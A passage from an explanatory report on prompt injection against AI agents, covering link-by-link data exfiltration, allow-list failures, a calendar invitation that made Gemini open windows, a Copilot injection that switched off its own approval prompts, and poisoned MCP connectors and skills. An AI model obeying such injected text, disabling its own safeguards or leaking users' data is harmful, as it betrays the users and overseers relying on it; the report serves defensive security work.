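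The rule also let Claude open links that it found on pages it had already fetched. In its September 2025 documentation, Anthropic mentioned this and warned of "residual risk". Paul exploited this by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and telling Claude to find the user's profile by following the links. Claude opened the link for the first letter of the user's name, which led to another page of letters, where it chose the second. Claude never composed an address, but the sequence of pages it opened spelled out the user's name, employer and home city in the server's records.

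The amount of data this channel can carry is easy to calculate. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one item out of *k* takes log₂ *k* such answers. A choice among 26 links therefore carries at most

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits,

and *n* choices carry at most *n* × log₂ 26. A twelve-letter name takes twelve visits after the first page, and those visits can carry up to about 56 bits, enough to pick out one string from roughly 95 million billion. The true figure for a name is lower because names are predictable. After "Christophe", the final "r" adds almost nothing.

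dyb counts 27 links on each of Paul's pages, the letters and a hyphen, which gives 4.75 bits a visit. The name, employer and city came to about 30 characters, so the whole theft took about 30 visits and carried some 143 bits. Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) describes a reproduction of the attack on a local test system. It used 37 symbols, adding the ten digits so that the links could spell out API keys. Each visit then carries about 5.2 bits. A 40-character key in that alphabet would take 40 visits, since the agent still spells out one character at a time.

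An attacker can reduce the number of visits needed by putting more links on each page. A page with one link for every pair of letters has 676 links, so each visit carries 9.4 bits and the twelve-letter name takes six visits. If the attacker only wants to know which of 1,000 companies employs the user, one page with 1,000 links is enough. A cap on visits therefore gives limited protection. Willison's example configuration allows five uses of the tool. If the first opens the starting page, the other four can reveal four letters with single-letter links or eight with pairs.

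Still, the channel carries far less data than the one in Claude Cowork. A 30-megabyte upload contains 240 million bits, which would take about 51 million visits at 4.7 bits each. That makes the channel impractical for stealing a mailbox, but it could leak a name, a password or a key.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. It paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. The fix makes the agent less useful because it can no longer follow links from page to page through a manual. dyb proposes allowing this on sites that the user names in the conversation, but that would not protect a user who sends the agent to the attacker's site. dyb also suggests watching for repeated visits to addresses that grow by one character at a time. This would have caught Paul's version of the attack but would miss some versions that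 label the links differently.

An attacker could probably still get some data out, because Claude can open addresses that its search tool returns, and a site owner can see which of their pages it opened. But to spell out a name this way, the attacker would have to get a suitable set of pages into the search results, which is far harder than putting 26 links on a page.

### What an allowed list can guarantee

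A list of allowed destinations prevents data theft through requests only if no destination on it gives an attacker access to the data it receives. Salesforce's list failed because a domain on it had changed owners, and Google's failed because it allowed webhook.site, which shows requests to whoever set up the receiving address. Anthropic's API relayed data by storing it in the attacker's account, and in EchoLeak a Microsoft service on an approved domain forwarded the request to an outside server. Checking only whether each domain belonged to a reputable company would have missed at least two of these four problems.

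Large sites that host material for the public are especially hard to judge as ways out. In January 2026 Willison described a leak from Superhuman, an email application that allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms runs on that domain and stores data sent in a web address. An injected email led Superhuman's assistant to send the contents of dozens of other messages, some financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw. dyb records a similar problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in June 2026. It involved the domain of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, and Anthropic removed it from the list of allowed domains.

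A more precise list of permitted destinations helps. Rehberger proposed approving one account instead of a whole service, and Anthropic's web fetch rule allowed exact addresses instead of domains. But an attacker who controls several permitted addresses can still receive a message through the agent's choice among them. The list also has to cover every program that acts on the agent's output. A list for Copilot Cowork's own network connections would not have stopped Teams from loading the images.

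For these reasons Willison calls it "a tricky proposition" to pick domains that nobody can use to carry data out. A list of allowed domains can still greatly reduce what an attacker can take, and how easily. ForcedLeak worked only because Noma found an expired domain among more than twenty entries, and Claude's web fetch rule limited attackers to taking a few letters at a time instead of whole documents. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, relies on similar limits on outbound requests.

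Administrators now have to make many of these judgements themselves, and vendors' instructions do not always make the risk clear. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* explains how to add outside data sources to the list of trusted addresses for one of its newer agents, using docs.google.com as the example. Superhuman's emails leaked through that same domain. An administrator who copies the example approves a domain where any stranger can set up a form to collect data. Data would leak only if the product also requested an address that the agent had composed, so the example does not show that Agentforce Coworker has the same flaw.

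## Harms that change something instead of leaking something

The Tymshare customer in Hardy's story destroyed the company's bills without learning anybody's secrets. Computer security has standard terms for distinguishing such damage from a leak. An attack on confidentiality lets someone learn what they should not know. An attack on integrity makes unauthorized changes to information or a system. An attack on availability leaves the owner unable to use something, perhaps because it no longer exists.

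In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) classified eight of his 16 documented prompt injection scenarios as confidentiality problems, five as integrity problems and three as availability problems. In one integrity case, hidden text in a Google Docs file turned an AI summary into a scam message with a phone number to call. In one availability case, text in an email made Microsoft's Copilot refuse to summarise it. Both attacks were fairly mild because the attacker could control only what the assistant wrote. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out that the same words can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

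### Two ingredients can be enough

A prompt injection attack that changes something, such as deleting a calendar entry, requires only that the agent read untrusted content and have a state-changing tool. The attacker just has to get an instruction in, whereas stealing data also requires getting the data out. The agent does not have to read anything private or report back, and the attacker may never find out whether the attack worked.

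This weakens Willison's usual advice to remove the agent's ability to send data out. An email assistant that can't send data anywhere can still delete mail if it has a delete tool. The attacker in the contract negotiation could make it delete a rival supplier's offer without learning what the offer said.

Rehberger demonstrated a more serious case with Claude Computer Use, an early Anthropic agent that operated a desktop computer. He put a short request on a web page to download and launch a program. The agent did both, and the program gave a remote server control of the computer. Whoever ran that server could then have stolen files, but the takeover did not require the agent to read or send any private data.

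In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) calls some of these other risks "even nastier" than data theft. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Ariel Fogel as saying that research has already shown attacks working with only two of the properties.

The two ingredients are enough for serious harm only if the tool can change something that matters. An agent that can only edit files in an empty test folder can do little harm. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) counts access to sensitive systems as a separate property for this reason, but a tool that can change something, such as by opening a window, always includes access to it.

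### Which harm needs which capability

The table covers cases where untrusted content reaches the model and the model follows the instructions in it. The last column shows when the email assistant would be exposed.

| Harm | What it damages | Must the agent read private data? | Must it send private data out? | Tool the attacker needs | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Confidentiality | Yes | Yes | Any outbound channel | Exposed if it can search old mail and send messages |
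| Payment | Integrity | No | No | A tool that pays or approves payments | Exposed if it can pay invoices |
| Deletion | Integrity and availability | No | No | A tool that deletes or overwrites | Exposed if it can delete mail or cancel meetings |
| Code execution | Potentially all three | No | No | A tool that runs commands, or one that writes files another program will run | Exposed if it can run programs, such as those in attachments |
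| Physical action | Integrity, and people's safety | No | No | A tool that controls a device | Exposed if it also controls the user's home |
| False information | Integrity | No | No | None | Always exposed, even if it can only summarise |

An agent doesn't need private data to make a payment, because the payment service can hold the card details and the agent only has to place the order. Attackers have already tried this outside the lab. SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* reports that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns on malicious websites. One hid a payment scam behind technical documentation, and the other promoted a fake cryptocurrency platform. The campaigns show that criminals think the method is worth trying, but not how many agents have paid.

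An injection can make an assistant give its user false information even when the assistant has no tools, as with the email assistant that could only summarise. An attacker can also choose who sees the false information. Rehberger found that Microsoft 365 Copilot had access to its user's name and job title, so an email could carry an injection that took effect only when a particular person, such as the chief executive, asked Copilot about that email.

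### A calendar invitation that opened a window

An injection can also affect physical objects through an assistant. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts and devices. Their attacker knows the victim's email address and sends a calendar invitation with an injection in its title. A stranger's invitation appears automatically only if Google Calendar is set to add invitations from everyone, rather than only from known senders or only after the user responds.

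Gemini at that time divided its work among several agents. One model, the orchestrator, talked to the user and called on specialised agents for the calendar, the home and other services. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent kept its context to itself. This should have stopped a hijacked calendar agent from reaching the user's windows. The attack got round it in three steps:

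1. The user asked what events were coming up, and the calendar agent fetched the titles, including the attacker's.
2. The calendar agent passed the titles to the orchestrator, as it had to do to answer the question. The injected text was now in the orchestrator's context.
3. The text told the orchestrator to wait for the user's next message. When the user thanked Gemini, the orchestrator started the home agent, which opened the windows.

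Other invitations turned on the boiler or the lights. In a simpler version, the calendar agent deleted one of the user's events at random. The attacker used the user's own permission to control the house or edit the calendar. The orchestrator mistook a meeting title for a request from the user, and Gemini acted without asking for confirmation. The attack on the windows would have worked even if the calendar had contained only the attacker's invitation.

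Nassi and colleagues examined 14 threats, including data theft and phishing, and rated each by impact and likelihood. For impact they took the highest of four scores, for financial loss, disruption, safety and privacy. For likelihood they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, where higher means easier for the attacker. Most of the attacks needed standard equipment (3), some computing skill (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and an everyday action by the user (2). The average is

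(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

which they class as "very likely". They report that 73% of the threats were of high to critical risk, although the ratings they list, ten out of 14, come to 71%.

These ratings are judgements, and some are open to dispute. The paper rates the open window as critical because someone could photograph the user through it, but rates the danger of burglary one grade lower, as "severe". "Very likely" describes how easy an attack is to mount, not how often Gemini obeyed. The paper gives no success rates, but the recorded demonstrations show that each of these actions was possible.

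The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google called the scenarios "theoretical" but said it had sped up work on its defences in response. It began requiring explicit approval for risky operations, including device control, and improved its detection of suspicious links and hidden instructions. Google also said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations in internal tests and found the defences robust.

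Nassi and colleagues estimated the combined effect of five defences without testing them. The defences included keeping the agents' contexts separate and asking for confirmation when an action follows from outside data. They assumed that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge and months of work. Those assumptions lower the average to 7/6, or about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely", so a slightly less demanding attack would change the label.

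### A coding agent that turned off its own approvals

The GitHub Copilot flaw (CVE-2025-53773) began with a permission that looked minor. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that the coding agent, running in Microsoft's editor VS Code, could create and change files in the user's project without asking, and saved each change to disk immediately instead of presenting it for review. More dangerous actions, such as running terminal commands, normally required the user's approval.

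The settings that controlled this approval could be in a file inside the project. One experimental option, available in the ordinary version of the editor, turned off every confirmation. In Rehberger's demonstration, the user asked Copilot about a source code file that contained an injection. Copilot added the option to the settings, where it took effect immediately, and then ran the attacker's terminal command. The command opened the calculator, a common, harmless way to prove that an attacker can run programs. Rehberger then showed that the same route could install malware and put the computer under remote control.

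The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. The injection could also have come from a web page, a bug report or the output of a tool. Rehberger also wrote a version in invisible characters, but it was much less reliable. Models often refused it, and the editor usually warned about such characters.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025 and credits two other researchers with finding it independently. Microsoft was already tracking the problem and released a fix in August. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* lists a severity of 7.8 out of 10, with user interaction required. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the official record, includes a CISA assessment from 13 August that lists the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none". As with EchoLeak, only researchers are known to have carried out the attack.

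Rehberger noted that Copilot could also change other project files that might lead to code execution, such as lists of automated tasks or MCP servers. He recommends that a person approve every file change before the agent saves it. According to The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin later found that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted his test attacks better than the other models, but that he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that users needed to keep confirming actions for the time being. That model is from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

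### How one change supplies a missing ingredient

Before the attack, a security reviewer might have written that Copilot could edit project files but could not run commands without approval. That was true when the session began, but one file edit let Copilot run commands without approval. A list of an agent's capabilities is reliable only if the agent can't change any of them, so the reviewer has to check what capabilities each state-changing tool could add.

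A state change can create any of the trifecta's three parts:

- **A way out.** Rehberger describes a ChatGPT plugin called Chat with Code that could manage a user's GitHub account. An injected web page caused it to make private repositories public, after which anyone could read the code. OpenAI removed the plugin. An email assistant that can't send mail but can edit mailbox settings has a similar weakness, because it could add a rule that forwards all future mail to an outsider.
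- **Private data.** In another of the Gemini attacks, an injected invitation opened the Zoom video app on the user's phone and joined the attacker's meeting. The assistant held no video of the user until then. Launching the app created the private data and the channel for sending it at the same moment.
- **Untrusted content.** If a hijacked coding agent adds a malicious MCP server to its configuration, the attacker can send it new instructions through that server's tools.

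mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's rule, asks whether "change state" includes an agent's internal state and considers this crucial for agents that keep lasting notes. The Copilot flaw is a good reason to include an agent's settings as well. It may not be an isolated case either, since Fogel described attacks in which an agent's own output redrew the boundaries of the sandbox that was supposed to contain it.

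The designer can prevent this kind of escalation by keeping settings, permissions and approval rules where the agent can't write to them. This causes little inconvenience, because people seldom need an agent to change its own limits and can make any needed changes themselves.

### An unpaid ticket from a fictional travel agent

The attacker may also be the customer, as at Tymshare. In *From Recon to Free Flights*, Amit (2026) works through an attack on Varda, an AI travel agent that he invented and modelled on the architecture of real systems. Amit is a researcher at Akamai, an internet security company that sells protection against such attacks. Because Varda is invented, the attack can't show how often a real system would fail.

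Varda has tools for searching and booking flights, taking and refunding payments, and sending email. Under its instructions, it must not confirm a booking without a successful payment on record. Normally, the customer picks a flight, the payment tool charges them and returns a transaction number, and the booking tool uses that number to issue the ticket.

The attacker first investigates the system through ordinary conversation. They work out the payment rule by asking what has to happen before a booking and noting how Varda words its refusals, then learn which tools exist and what information the booking tool needs, including the transaction number. Finally, they write a false payment result into the conversation. The model may mistake this for a real result, since both reach it as text in the same context. If it does, Varda treats the payment as complete and issues the ticket.

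The attacker doesn't need another customer's data, and the only untrusted content is their own message. They also don't need to persuade Varda to break its rule, because Varda treats the payment as on record, which satisfies the rule. The payment check fails because the company lets the language model decide whether its accounts show the payment.

Amit proposes that every system behind the agent check its inputs independently. The booking system should look up the transaction number in the payment records and refuse to issue a ticket if it isn't there. This would stop a forged number, but an attacker might buy a cheap ticket and reuse its genuine number for an expensive flight. The system should also confirm that the amount and customer match and that nobody has used the payment before. Ordinary software can do these checks without a language model, and the result doesn't depend on what anyone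 writes in the chat.

### What makes a change severe

Whether an injection does any harm often depends on whether the receiving system checks the action. If Varda's booking system verifies payments, a hijacked Varda can only submit a request that the system rejects. A light switch has no records to check a command against and turns on whatever the reason for the command, so the check has to come earlier, for example from a person who approves the command.

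When an action does go through, the harm depends largely on how easily someone can reverse it. Nassi and colleagues rate disruption as "minor" if it is easy to undo, such as a light turned off or a meeting deleted, "severe" if undoing it takes significant effort, and "critical" if the user loses control of an account. But reversing an action doesn't always reverse its consequences. A user can close a window in seconds, but a burglar may already have been inside. A user can easily reschedule a deleted meeting only if they notice it is gone, and a random deletion gives them little reason to check. Nassi and colleagues therefore recommend that assistants report what they have done and offer a button to undo it.

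The email assistant's tools differ in how easily their effects can be undone. A message in the deleted items folder can usually be recovered for a while. A sent message generally can't be recalled, and a bank transfer may be irreversible too.

The value at stake limits some losses. On the Gemini study's scale, a loss under $100 is minor and one over $10,000 is critical. A payment tool with a $50 limit per transaction can't cause a critical loss in one payment, but it could over several hundred, so it should also have a daily or monthly limit. Some losses aren't financial, and the deleted offer in the contract negotiation might hurt the user far more than losing all the money the assistant could spend.

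Broad permissions let an attacker choose the worst available action. Gemini's calendar agent could edit events, but the orchestrator could also reach the home and other apps on the phone, so a malicious meeting title could make it open a window in the user's home. Copilot's final command ran on the developer's computer, where it could affect far more than the project. An assistant with separate narrow tools for reading events and for changing one event the user has selected would let a hijacker do much less. Nassi and colleagues also observe that attacking more people takes almost no extra effort, since the attacker only has to send more invitations.

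### Why ordinary access control does not settle it

Access control, which limits what each program may change, would prevent these harms in many badly designed agents. An assistant that only summarises mail does not need a delete tool, and Copilot should never have had permission to edit its own approval settings. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list excessive privileges among the main weaknesses of agents with tools. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege, the long-standing principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires.

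But the Gemini user may well have wanted an assistant that could open windows. Access rules typically depend on who is making a request, what action they want and what it will affect. The user's assistant makes the same request to open the bedroom window whether the user asked for fresh air or an attacker's calendar invitation triggered it. A rule can limit what the agent may do, but within those limits it can't separate the user's wishes from the attacker's. The user can't easily step in either because, as Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos points out, they never see the attack.

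Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this problem "agency control" and treat it as a separate security objective. An agent should not exceed its tool privileges, its organisation's policy or its user's intent. Access control can enforce tool privileges directly, and policy as far as someone can turn it into rules, but it cannot enforce the user's intent because it has no record of that intent.

One defense is to grant narrower permissions that last for only one request. Someone who asks about this week's events needs a tool for reading the calendar, so the harness could withhold the home tools until the user mentions the house. That would have stopped the attack on the house's windows. It helps less when the request is broad, such as "handle whatever my inbox requires", because the user has then approved almost any action in advance.

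Narrow permissions also fail if the attacker wants the same kind of action as the user. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to pay a supplier's invoice, and hidden text in the invoice substitutes the attacker's bank account. The user did ask for a payment, perhaps of that exact amount, so the permission is valid. A list of approved accounts would block the transfer, but it would also block the first payment to any genuine new supplier until someone had checked the account details.

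## Tools and connectors that users combine themselves

The maker of a connector can check what it does, but nobody checks the combination when a user attaches a notebook, a web reader and a chat service to the same agent. The agent has all the capabilities of its tools, so it can read whatever any of them can read and send that data wherever any of them can send data.

Two connectors that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose one connector only reads the user's private notes. Strangers can't write to the notes, and the connector can't send anything out. Another connector fetches public web pages. A hostile page might hijack the agent, but an agent with only this connector has little to leak. An agent with both has the whole lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content, and a way to send data out, because it can put text from the notes in the address of a page it fetches.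 The maker of the notes connector had no reason to think about hostile web pages, and the maker of the web connector didn't know the notes existed.

*Trivial Trojans* (2025) describes a similar pairing of a malicious weather connector and a legitimate banking connector, and notes that users have no easy way to set a boundary between them. Willison points out that vendors could block the path by which data leaves their own products, but can't do this for combinations that users assemble.

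### Counting the dangerous combinations

Suppose a user has nine connectors, and for simplicity each has only one capability. Three read private data (notes, contacts and bank statements), four bring in untrusted content (a news feed, a forum, product reviews and a public bug tracker) and two send data out (a chat service and a blog). Any choice of one from each group completes the trifecta, so the number of dangerous triples is

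3 × 4 × 2 = 24.

If the user adds one more outward connector, the number of dangerous triples rises by 12, to 3 × 4 × 3 = 36.

Removing the blog from the original set leaves 12 dangerous triples, and removing the chat service as well leaves none. To eliminate the triples by removing sources of untrusted content instead, the user would have to give up four connectors.

These numbers aren't probabilities. An attacker needs only one triple that works, so 36 may be hardly more dangerous than 24.

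An email connector that can both read and send mail supplies all three capabilities by itself. If the user adds one to the original nine, it joins every group, and there are 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 ways to fill the three roles, including one that uses the email connector for all three. Removing the blog and the chat service no longer helps, because the agent can still send email.

### GitHub: from a public issue to private repositories

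GitHub's connector has all three capabilities by itself. A GitHub repository holds a project's files, and anyone with an account can normally post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs, a company that sells security tools for agents. The user had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. The agent was Claude 4 Opus in Anthropic's desktop application.

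1. The attacker posted an issue on the public repository that contained an injection.
2. The user asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent read the injection and used the same GitHub access to open the user's private repositories.
4. It put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the project, on the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and their salary. The attack used a permission that covered all the user's repositories. By default, the application asks for confirmation before each tool call, which should have caught the attack. Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching.

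Invariant Labs argues that GitHub alone can't fix this with a patch, because the connector's code has no flaw. That seems right, although the user could have prevented the theft by giving the agent access to the public repository only. The company finds such fixed permissions too rigid and recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. This would have stopped the attack at the third step. But the rule in its example compares only GitHub calls. If the agent also had a chat connector and the user had asked about a private repository, the agent could still post that repository's contents in the chat. The rule would also hinder a programmer whose task involves two repositories.

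### Supabase: a support ticket and full database rights

In the Supabase attack, which Willison (2025) recounts from General Analysis's report, a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets, and the agent copies secret tokens into a ticket that the attacker can read. The database has row-level security, rules that determine which records each account may see. These rules limit customers to their own tickets, but the agent connects under an administrative role that is exempt from them, so it can read the table of tokens as well as the tickets.

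Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes part of this account. It says that MCP does not bypass row-level security and that there has been no reported leak from any customer through MCP, but it acknowledges that the connector ran with higher privileges in this case. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, because row-level security worked for ordinary accounts and the agent was using a more privileged one.

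Supabase had already tried to make the model more careful by wrapping the results of database queries in warnings not to follow any commands inside them. It also checked that less capable models, which are easier to trick, did not fall for the attack, and it experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and Supabase now advises developers never to connect an agent to production data, the live records of real customers. The advice is sound, but the company admits that many people who build software mainly by prompting an AI have no separate test database, so they would have to change how they work to follow it.

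Supabase's read-only setting stops the agent from writing to the ticket, but an agent that reads the tokens from the database can still leak them through another connector, such as one that posts chat messages. In 2025 Willison urged Supabase to warn users more explicitly, and its setup instructions now begin by recommending the company's security guidance.

### WhatsApp: a connector that the agent never called

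Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp connector, which could read and send the user's messages, and to a second connector controlled by the attacker. The second connector was dangerous even though it offered only a random fact of the day.

A model reads the descriptions of all available tools, even those it doesn't use. The second connector's description was harmless when the user installed it, but the next time the connector started, it supplied a new description containing an injection about how to send WhatsApp messages. The applications did not tell users when a description changed, so the user's earlier approval still applied. When the agent next sent a message, it sent it to the attacker's phone number and included the user's chat history.

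The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool. Running that connector in a sandbox would not have helped, because the harm came from text the agent read. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because the attacker was the recipient.

The user still had to confirm the message, but the confirmation window showed an unfamiliar number and what looked like a one-word greeting. A long run of spaces pushed the stolen history out of view to the right, and the window had no visible scrollbar.

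Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published six days earlier, had named this kind of attack "tool poisoning". Because of such attacks, a user reviewing a set of connectors must treat each description as untrusted content unless they trust both what its author has written and what the author might write later.

Two days after the first demonstration, Invariant Labs added a version without the second connector. The attacker only sent the user a WhatsApp message. The agent read it when listing recent chats and leaked the user's contacts. The researchers found this attack slightly harder and suggest that models may give less weight to a tool's output than to its description, although they did not test that explanation.

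### How common the ingredients are

These cases show that particular combinations were dangerous, but not how often users assemble one. The largest relevant survey, *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,360 public MCP servers, the programs behind connectors, which offered 12,230 tools. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions and flagged 5,666 as potentially risky. The researchers then ran the flagged tools in a real application, and reviewers checked the results and confirmed that 1,062 of the tools were risky.

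| Confirmed capability | Tools | Share of tools | Servers | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 | 4.0% | 128 | 9.4% |
| Reads private data | 406 | 3.3% | 155 | 11.4% |
| Sends data out | 190 | 1.6% | 96 | 7.1% |
| At least one of these | 1,062 | 8.7% | 370 | 27.2% |
| All three | 2 | Under 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Most servers are therefore harmless by this measure, and almost none completes the trifecta alone. The danger comes mainly from combining them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a user picked servers from this sample at random. The chance that none of ten could send data out would be

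(1 − 96/1,360)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48.

If we do the same for the other two capabilities and allow for overlaps, ten servers chosen at random have about a one in five chance of supplying all three. With twenty servers, the chance is about three in five. Real users choose connectors that work well together, which probably makes a complete set more likely.

The survey's counts are also probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers had difficulty getting, and others would not run reliably. The paper counts only three of its 54 communication and email servers as bringing in outside text, even though anyone can write to an inbox. The sample is small compared with what exists now. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate by Censys, which scans the internet, of more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints in May 2026.

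Zhao and colleagues then tested whether tools that strangers had written would work together in an attack. They built ten chains of three tools, nine by randomly matching tools from different servers and one from a single server. They ran each chain ten times in Cursor, which they had set to run tools without asking. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The chain that never worked combined a web reader, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections. Chains of more closely related tools succeeded more often, so attacks are easier with the sort of set that a person would assemble for a job.

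The choice of model mattered even more. The researchers tested seven models on a chain that fetched a page, read a file and sent an email, using three injections and several applications. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most runs, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts. The injections were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the model might have done better.

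Poisoned descriptions like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration appear to be rare. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) searched four public registries and found between one and nine servers with suspicious descriptions in each. Most were demonstrations, and five seemed to be honest mistakes in which the description included an instruction to call another tool. But a search like this covers only the descriptions that servers offer at the time, so it would have missed Invariant Labs' connector before its description changed.

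Users are giving agents more powerful tools. Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined about 177,000 public MCP tools and found that the share of downloads going to tools that take actions, rather than read or reason, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The study had no data on whether agents called the tools. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. A browser in which the user is logged in to their accounts supplies the entire trifecta, even if the user has added few or no connectors.

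### Skills from strangers

Users also add skills, which can be riskier than connectors because an agent is supposed to follow their instructions. A skill can cause harm with tools the agent already has. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests malicious skills. In one task, the user asks the agent to send a status email, and a template in the skill adds a hidden recipient.

The benchmark has 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub, a public marketplace, where they had many downloads. The researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular legitimate skills. They ran eight models with a minimal set of tools, and ran most of the models again inside a full agent product, such as Claude Code or Codex. The table gives results for five of the models.

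| Model | Attacks that succeeded, minimal tools | Attacks blocked, minimal tools | Attacks that succeeded, full product | Attacks blocked, full product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 of 91 | 30 | 33 of 91 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku | 27 | 1 | 72 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43 | 0 | 64 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 55 | 0 | 54 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | 5 | Not tested | Not tested |

Attack success rates with minimal tools ranged from 19% to 82%. Rates were often higher with the full products because they were better at carrying out the skill's instructions and so reached the malicious step more often. Claude Haiku's low rate with minimal tools is weak evidence of caution, because 56 of those runs were inconclusive. The agents were most vulnerable when the malicious step looked like ordinary setup, such as changing a configuration file or connecting a service.

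Scanning the skills before installation helped, but results varied widely by scanner. VirusTotal, which runs files past many antivirus programs, flagged none of the 91 malicious packages. Four scanners from other sources each flagged between 26 and 50. A language model with a prompt by Zhuang and colleagues flagged 80, along with two of the 50 harmless packages. The same team designed most of the attacks, so the prompt may do less well against attacks designed by others.

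AgentTrap selects its tasks to cover 16 kinds of harm evenly, so it can't show how many skills on the market are malicious. It cites an audit, Semia, which examined 13,728 public skills and found at least one critical risk in more than half. Those risks include careless design, such as a missing request for approval, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all skills are attacks.

### Searching a set of tools for dangerous paths

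A scanner that checks each package separately can't find a danger that exists only when packages are combined. Invariant Labs (2025), which the security company Snyk had recently bought, proposed toxic flow analysis in July 2025 to find such dangers. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a way to send that data out. Such a flow can occur even when every tool in it works as intended.

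Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes how the software first graphs the orders in which an agent could use its tools, and labels each tool by how trustworthy its content is, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. The software then looks for dangerous paths through the graph and scores them. For the user with nine connectors, one such path runs from the forum to the bank statements to the blog.

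Checking an agent's full set of tools once is enough to find out whether it has the trifecta, because adding a tool never removes a capability. Invariant Labs says that a proper analysis has to consider every possible combination of tools, which is about a million (2²⁰) for 20 tools, but this question doesn't require that. The graph helps the user decide which tool to remove, because it shows which paths exist and which removal would break most of them.

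The result depends on how accurate the labels are. The current version of the scanner, Snyk's *Agent Scan*, finds the agents on a computer from their configuration files, then collects the names and descriptions of their tools and the text of their skills. These descriptions can omit important capabilities. Embrace the Red's *Security Advisory* reports that a Slack connector, originally from Anthropic, could leak data even when it posted to a private channel, because Slack fetched a preview of any link in the message, which sent a request to an outside server. A label based on the description "posts a message to a channel" could easily leave out this risk.

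Labels can also make harmless tools look dangerous. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, running the tools confirmed the risk in fewer than one in five of those whose descriptions looked risky, though some of the rest couldn't be tested. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that this kind of error usually causes just an unnecessary question or refusal, whereas a harmless label on a dangerous tool may let it get past a rule.

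A scan before use has other limits. It can't check what a stranger will write in tomorrow's support ticket, or determine whether a database holds test records or real customer data. It can miss later changes to a connector's description, although Snyk offers businesses a version that repeats the scan at intervals. The scan itself also carries a risk, because Snyk's tool has to start some connectors to read their descriptions, and starting a malicious one runs its code. The tool requires the user's approval first, and Snyk recommends a sandbox for connectors from unknown sources.

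Invariant Labs' announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is hard to say how well the method works in practice. *AgentFlow* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents' source code, where it can trace how data moves between tools instead of inferring it from descriptions. This suits developers, but users who attach connectors to a finished product usually have no source code to examine.

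### Whether users can judge a combination

Willison thinks users have to avoid the trifecta themselves because vendors won't protect them. Leaving the decision with users has some merit, since they know which of their files are sensitive and which correspondents they trust, and a connector's maker can't know that. Willison's three conditions are also short enough to remember.

The available studies suggest that most people would struggle to apply them. In *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), participants were generally unfamiliar with new kinds of attack on agents, and 45% were willing to use agents with MCP for sensitive material such as personal notes and code. An agent that only reads private notes is fairly safe, but it becomes a problem if the same people later add a web reader without realizing that this makes the agent less safe. Professionals have difficulties too. *Let the Agent Do It?*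 (2026), based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners often understand agents mainly through what they can see, but the preview request in the Slack case and the changed description in the WhatsApp case were both out of sight.

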